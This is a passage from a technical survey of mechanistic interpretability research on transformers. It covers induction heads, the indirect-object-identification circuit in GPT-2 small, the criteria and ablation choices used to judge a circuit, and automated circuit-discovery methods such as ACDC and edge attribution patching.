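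Two products of matrices have to come out right. When the previous-token head gives all its attention to the preceding token, the K-composition term for the pair A and B is

$$e_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$$

This number must be high when the same token is on both sides and low when the tokens differ. The induction head's $W_K$ must therefore read from the directions the previous-token head writes to, and its $W_Q$ must turn the current token into a query that matches the resulting key. The second product is the induction head's expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E$, which must raise the score of whichever token the head attends to. Neither condition depends on which tokens A and B are, so the circuit also works on pairs that never occurred together in training.

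One layer is not enough in practice. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. A two-layer transformer can solve it with one head per layer.

### Discovery by inspection

Elhage and colleagues began with a two-layer attention-only model and asked which of its heads composed with one another. For each pair of heads, they calculated a score for each kind of composition. For K-composition the score is

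$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs showed nothing. The exception was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

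To find out what this composition was for, they plotted the heads' attention patterns on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the next token, for example in the repeated name "Dursley". The heads still did this when the team tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless.

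They also checked the weights by applying the eigenvalue test for copying to both of the products described above, and the results were strongly positive for every induction head. A high composition score did not guarantee this, because the score measures only how large a product is and would have been just as high with negative eigenvalues. In a further experiment, they limited the paths through the model and found that virtual attention heads contributed little to its predictions.

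The original scores contained an error. A shortcut in the team's software measured only how far a second-layer head's query used the same directions the first-layer head had written to, rather than composition in general. Induction heads do this, so the faulty score made them stand out and hid other kinds of composition. The corrected scores still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

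Even so, this is a clear case of people finding a mechanism they had not set out to find. They used weights and attention patterns, without a tool that translates activations into words. The model was small, with no MLPs and few pairs of heads to check, which helped a great deal. Less than three months later, members of the same team wrote that they could not yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

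### The jump in in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Since the team could not trace the weights of large models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score.

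More than one mechanism can satisfy this definition. The team saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds positional information to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to attend to the token after that copy. A behavioural test cannot distinguish this circuit from the one that uses K-composition.

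Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it falls as predictions improve. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap jumped to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period as the jump. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their gap did not jump.

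The team had causal evidence for small models. They removed heads one at a time and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the team regarded this as only suggestive evidence that the heads were its main source, because MLPs and heads can produce in-context learning together.

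Another experiment changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change gives a head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

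Later studies of small models support this part of the argument. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output in a trained two-layer model. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so most of it came from the second-layer induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced another small model to 19 parameters. Three of them grew large during training and together formed an induction head. A model restricted to those three learned in nearly the same way.

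For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence. They did not remove any heads from these models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each from training, so two changes were more likely to appear to coincide. They also suggested a plausible alternative, that the jump might be the point at which a model learns to compose heads in general, with induction heads as one of the results.

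In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the matching words in translated sentences. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. The mechanism may therefore extend beyond literal copying, but a few chosen examples cannot show how much of in-context learning it explains.

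### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model should answer "Lima". Copying cannot produce this answer because "Lima" does not appear in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads whose outputs encode the task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these outputs gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without any useful examples.

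Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured how far the model recovered the correct answer. They took the top 2% of heads on this measure and the top 2% on a measure of induction. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others.

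Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks, as earlier studies had found. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, and vice versa. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

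The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with scale. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three other models. It also found that removing induction heads did more harm the further into a text the model was predicting, while the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off.

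Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed the other way. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did.

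*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) weakens this idea. Its training method ignores errors on tokens that an induction circuit could predict, so training rewards copying less. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and no sudden jump, but they could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment does not rule out that they help. It does show that the jump, which the argument about large models relied heavily on, is poor evidence about where few-shot learning comes from.

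### Units outside the textbook design

Even in small models trained only on induction, the circuit can differ from the textbook version. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe the weights of attention-only models as sums of simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match the current token against what head 1 copied". In a model with three layers of one head each, the two heads of an induction circuit can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They found that the model's starting weights determined which pair formed the circuit.

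They then trained two five-layer models on a task that requires two lookups. Given "B C … A B … A", the model has to go from A to B, then from B to C, and answer C. The textbook solution uses four simple actions, each in a single layer. One attends to the previous token, two make the matches, and one reads out the answer. To see what the models had learned, the team expressed their weights in terms of 1,428 possible actions. They repeatedly deleted the action whose removal did the least harm, until any further deletion would have raised the loss above a set limit.

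The search recovered the four expected units in both models, along with helper units that are not part of the standard design:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| Expected units plus helpers | 0.922 (3 helpers) | 0.844 (1 helper) |
| Expected units alone | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The paper's main text says the helpers improve accuracy marginally, but these figures from its appendix show a large effect. All are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the team tested each version on 64 sequences. If so, the first model got 21 more sequences right with the helpers and the second got 8 more, so the evidence from the second is weaker.

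Some of the helpers are easy to interpret. One in the first model makes the same match in layer 2 that an expected unit makes in layer 3. The helper in the second model has a negative weight, which reduces a token's attention to copies of itself. This fits the team's explanation that helpers keep attention away from irrelevant tokens.

Testing the first model only for the textbook circuit's four units would have found all of them but missed much of what made the model accurate. The search found the rest because it started from everything the model had learned and removed what was unnecessary. But it could choose only from actions that the team had derived in advance for this kind of task, in models without MLPs. The helpers are new combinations of those actions, and the search could not have found any other kind of action.

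## What must be shown before a subgraph counts as a circuit

Musat and colleagues ran the four units of the textbook induction circuit alone and accuracy fell, which showed that the circuit was incomplete in their models. Any claim to have found a circuit needs checks of this kind, since removing almost any part of a model does some damage. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal, and applied these criteria to a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the most studied language model circuit.

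### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary" next. Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

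Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The metric excludes all other tokens, although the correct name's probability averaged only 49%. It therefore measures how strongly the model favors one name over the other, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

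The team ran a circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over a second set of prompts. They did the same for the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads play no part in the circuit. Each prompt in the second set uses three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The averages keep what is constant across these prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next, but lose the information about which name has occurred twice.

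### How the circuit works

The team traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. It takes one head's activations from a three-name prompt and feeds them into the original run along chosen routes only, for example straight to the logits or into the queries of a particular later head. This separates a head's direct effect from the effects it has through other heads. The team first found the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that act on those, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

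| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | write the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
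| Name mover | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | replace the name movers if these are removed |

The evidence is strongest for the three name movers. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check whether they copy names in general, the team multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

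The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers through Q-composition. They pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Altering the position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The circuit therefore uses the induction heads to help point to an earlier "John", not to predict the token that followed it, which was the role described in the last section.

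Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why the model has two negative name mover heads. They suggest that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ that of the circuit run alone. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without", so $M \setminus K$ is the model with the set of heads $K$ ablated. The three criteria are:

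- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the full model. A complete circuit also performs about as well as the model when any set $K$ of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Since $K$ can be empty, every complete circuit is faithful. In a minimal circuit, every head affects performance, though for some heads the effect may appear only after other heads are removed.

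Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that contains two identical chains of components, either of which can do the task alone. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. The first chain alone is faithful, because it scores 4, as the model does. It is also minimal, because removing any part of it reduces the score to 0. But it is not complete, because if $K$ is the whole first chain, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still scores 4 because the second chain is intact.

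The two chains together pass all three tests. Removing one part of the first chain has no effect while the second chain works, so a test that removed one part at a time would wrongly reject every part of the circuit. The definition of minimality avoids this by letting us remove the second chain first, after which each part of the first makes a difference of 4. Adding an idle head to the two chains would give a circuit that is faithful and complete but not minimal.

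### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name to the output. The team picked the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers.

They then looked at what these heads do in an undamaged model. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work when damaged, but they did not test this.

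Backup heads make ablation harder to interpret. Removing the name movers lowers the score by only 5%, even though they contribute most of it in an ordinary run, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of what a component normally contributes. An explanation of how GPT-2 small normally completes these sentences could leave out the backup heads, but completeness requires them because it also covers how the model would behave if components were removed.

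### How well the circuit did

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the model's, so Wang and colleagues reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. However, they left all the MLP layers intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore rely on MLP computation that the circuit does not describe.

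Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Each head had to change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$.

Completeness was the hardest test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the team sampled them. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between circuit and model as much as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by the team's own definition. The subsets that revealed this contained heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

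A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the full circuit, even though it was more accurate. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the way of measuring its faithfulness. They expressed faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

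$$100 \times \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

This gives 87% with the original method. The team identified six choices that go into such a test, including what to remove, what to replace it with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

The choices greatly affected the score. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. The test matched the original hypothesis most closely when it also kept to the circuit's token positions, and the median score was then well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average. Under some combinations, the circuit scored below 0% on some prompts because it ranked the wrong name above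 the correct one. Using more prompts to compute the averages steadily raised the score.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while doing much better or worse on individual prompts.

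Other circuits have also scored far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a scale on which 1 is a perfect match, and reports 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. The Gemma circuit's score improved slowly, with some reversals, as the circuit was allowed more features. The score of 3.48 is just as much a failure to match the model, because the circuit leaves out parts that normally hold the behaviour back.

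Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that faithfulness is meaningless. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, which implies that the connection is not part of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information, which implies that it is. In an earlier comparison, three search algorithms that used replacement were judged against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three appeared to fail. When they were set to remove connections and judged against the circuit that replacement requires, all three recovered it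 perfectly.

Likewise, zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, and mean ablation suits those who want only the choice between names. This reasoning is a good way to choose between kinds of ablation, but it doesn't help with the order of averaging or the number of reference prompts, which nobody would regard as part of the task. For those, researchers can at best report their exact procedure and give the spread across prompts as well as the average.

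### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit might be faithful under a carefully specified test even though other circuits do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

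The team then asked what each neuron in these circuits might be computing. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two versions always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ. For each circuit, the team listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, and found 536 on average.

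Working in the opposite direction did not help. They started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, then changed those neurons' activations to check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The first of these tests only required a circuit to be faithful. The model with two redundant chains has at least three faithful circuits (each chain alone and the pair), but only the pair is complete. Requiring completeness and minimality would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it would not determine which logic gates a given circuit implements. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the explanations to one. They also suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving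 out any component, which is similar to requiring completeness.

Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a behaviour, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses, because several incompatible explanations would pass the same tests.

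It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models, because nobody can search one exhaustively for circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks narrow the choice. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

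One test of an interpretability method is whether it also finds explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

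### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further requirements in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. They tested both requirements in five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

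For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an automatic method scored every component, and the top 10% became that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they removed circuits by setting their activations to zero. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

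$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts it no more than removing another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani did all of this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods:

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
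|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median), method 1 | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median), method 2 | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, method 1 | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, method 2 | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific, while those made of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. Most of the larger circuits mattered to their tasks, since removing them usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but they also mattered to other tasks. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

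The choice of scoring method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit found this way can therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

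Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap could be legitimate, because models may have learned general-purpose parts that many behaviours use. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. These shared parts may be worth studying, but finding them in a circuit for addition does little to explain addition. Earlier researchers had taken shared heads as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. This result weakens that inference, because the heads might be needed for almost every task.

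These findings apply most directly to circuits an algorithm selects by taking the highest-scoring components. Wang and colleagues excluded MLP layers from their circuit and tested what each class of heads did, so their account is much more than a list of important parts. Large components can also be specific to a task. When Li and Subramani removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. The separation was less clear for the other five tasks.

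### The model or the dataset?

These results make it hard to speak of *the* circuit for a behaviour. Once researchers fix the prompts, components, ablation and metric, a subgraph's score is an objective fact about the model, but changing any of these may change which subgraph scores best. Rai and colleagues found that even rewording a standard task or changing its subject matter often produces a circuit that fails on the original version.

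Reading circuits from the weights, which are the same for every prompt, would avoid this dependence, but superposition makes this difficult. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that superposition can produce a large virtual weight between two features that are never active together. The weight then suggests a connection that the model does not use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens. Data are therefore needed to tell which connections matter, though they could be a broad sample of text instead of prompts written for one task.

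Models can also be trained to make their circuits easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) reports that transformers trained to have sparse weights, with most connections absent, contain circuits that are "global rather than datapoint dependent". This shows that circuits need not depend on the data, but it does not provide a way to find such circuits in ordinary models.

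*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that deciding where a circuit begins and ends is the central problem, and that researchers have mistaken it for a detail. The essay starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that training selects, and argues that the picture's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit. It then suggests working backwards, by looking for things that training selects together and drawing the circuit's boundaries around them. The boundaries would then depend more on the model's training history and less on a researcher's choice of prompts and metric. CarolusRenniusVitellius describes the proposal as incomplete.

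A more practical test is whether a circuit predicts behaviour on prompts not used to find it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small works by ruling out whichever name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They split the prompt into separate sentences and added one in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account of the circuit did not cover.

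## Automatic search for the parts behind a chosen behaviour

Wang and colleagues traced their name-choosing circuit by hand, through a series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this stage with an algorithm that tries removing each of a model's connections in turn and keeps those the behaviour needs. Later methods are faster or handle backup heads better, but a person still has to choose the behaviour.

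### What a search needs

A search starts with a behaviour that the model shows reliably. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researcher then writes pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In this example, the corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. The metric for this behaviour is the total probability of end years after 17 minus that of all the others.

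Finally, the researcher decides which parts of the model count as nodes. The usual graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. Every node can send information to all later ones through the residual stream, and a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so the graph has about 32,000 edges.

As with any patching experiment, the search traces only the difference between the two prompts, so here it would largely miss the parts that determine that a two-digit number comes next. Writing good pairs also takes a lot of work. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library of 13 search algorithms, 11 of which need such pairs. They think this requirement has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their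 library can generate the corrupted prompts from a user's own data.

### Removing one edge at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues is called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It compares the model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ that remain after some edges have gone, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

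This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output node and pick one of its incoming edges.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts, with the saved activation on that edge, and measure the KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
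5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for each earlier node until the input.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.20. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.21, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.40. Each test depends on which edges have already been removed, so the order of testing can affect the result.

The search has to run the model again for every edge. One search on the name task took 8 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Search time rises quickly with model size because larger models have more edges and each run takes longer.

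### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these repeated runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one. It then makes one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how sensitive an output is to every number inside the network. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated effect on the metric $M$ is

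$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient, which gives the change in $M$ per unit of change in the input to $v$. The method keeps the edges with the largest estimates, ignoring their signs.

Suppose an edge carries a single number $x$, and the metric rises by 2 for each unit of $x$ until $x$ reaches 2, then stays at 4. If $x$ is 1.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gradient is 2 and the estimate is (0 − 1.5) × 2 = −3. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 3 to 0, so the estimate is exact.

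Now let $x$ be 3 on the clean prompt. Patching lowers the metric from 4 to 0, a true effect of −4. But the metric is flat at $x = 3$, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. The method would discard an edge that the whole behaviour depends on. Real models also have flat regions. For example, an attention weight cannot exceed 1, so a head that already gives a token nearly all its attention barely responds to a stronger match.

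Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem by averaging gradients taken at several points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings, their method, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), calculates

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

They found that five steps were enough. In the example, suppose $x$ moves in proportion to the blend of embeddings. The five steps put $x$ at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, where the gradients are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. The gradients average 1.2, so the estimate is −3 × 1.2 = −3.6, close to the true −4.

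One variant blends each layer's activations instead of the embeddings and takes longer. Another, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path between the prompts with one that adapts to the model, and needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods did better because they scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer highly, and this task depends on that edge. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. Neither method matched exact patching on the name task, where their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, measured by logit difference.

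### Recovery of known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already worked out. On the task about years, it selected 68 edges, which were all in the hand-found circuit and covered all five of its component types. Their version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of it. On the name task, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It included the negative name movers only when the threshold was very low, and then it also included several heads that are not in the hand-found circuit.

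EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, using a fraction of the computation. Yet for a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Poor estimates can often still recover a circuit, because that only requires ranking the important edges above the rest.

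Recovering a known circuit is weaker evidence than discovering a new one, partly because the known circuit is an unreliable standard. Wang and colleagues showed that their own circuit was incomplete. When ACDC returns a head outside that circuit, the comparison counts it as an error, even if the head belongs there and people missed it.

The answer key also helps researchers choose settings. Conmy and colleagues scored recovery on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the years task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the task's own metric. Someone studying an unexplained behaviour, who has no answer key, could not check which setting had worked.

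### Standings on a common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, so it needs no answer key. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: choosing a name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It fixes the prompt pairs and keeps some test prompts private.

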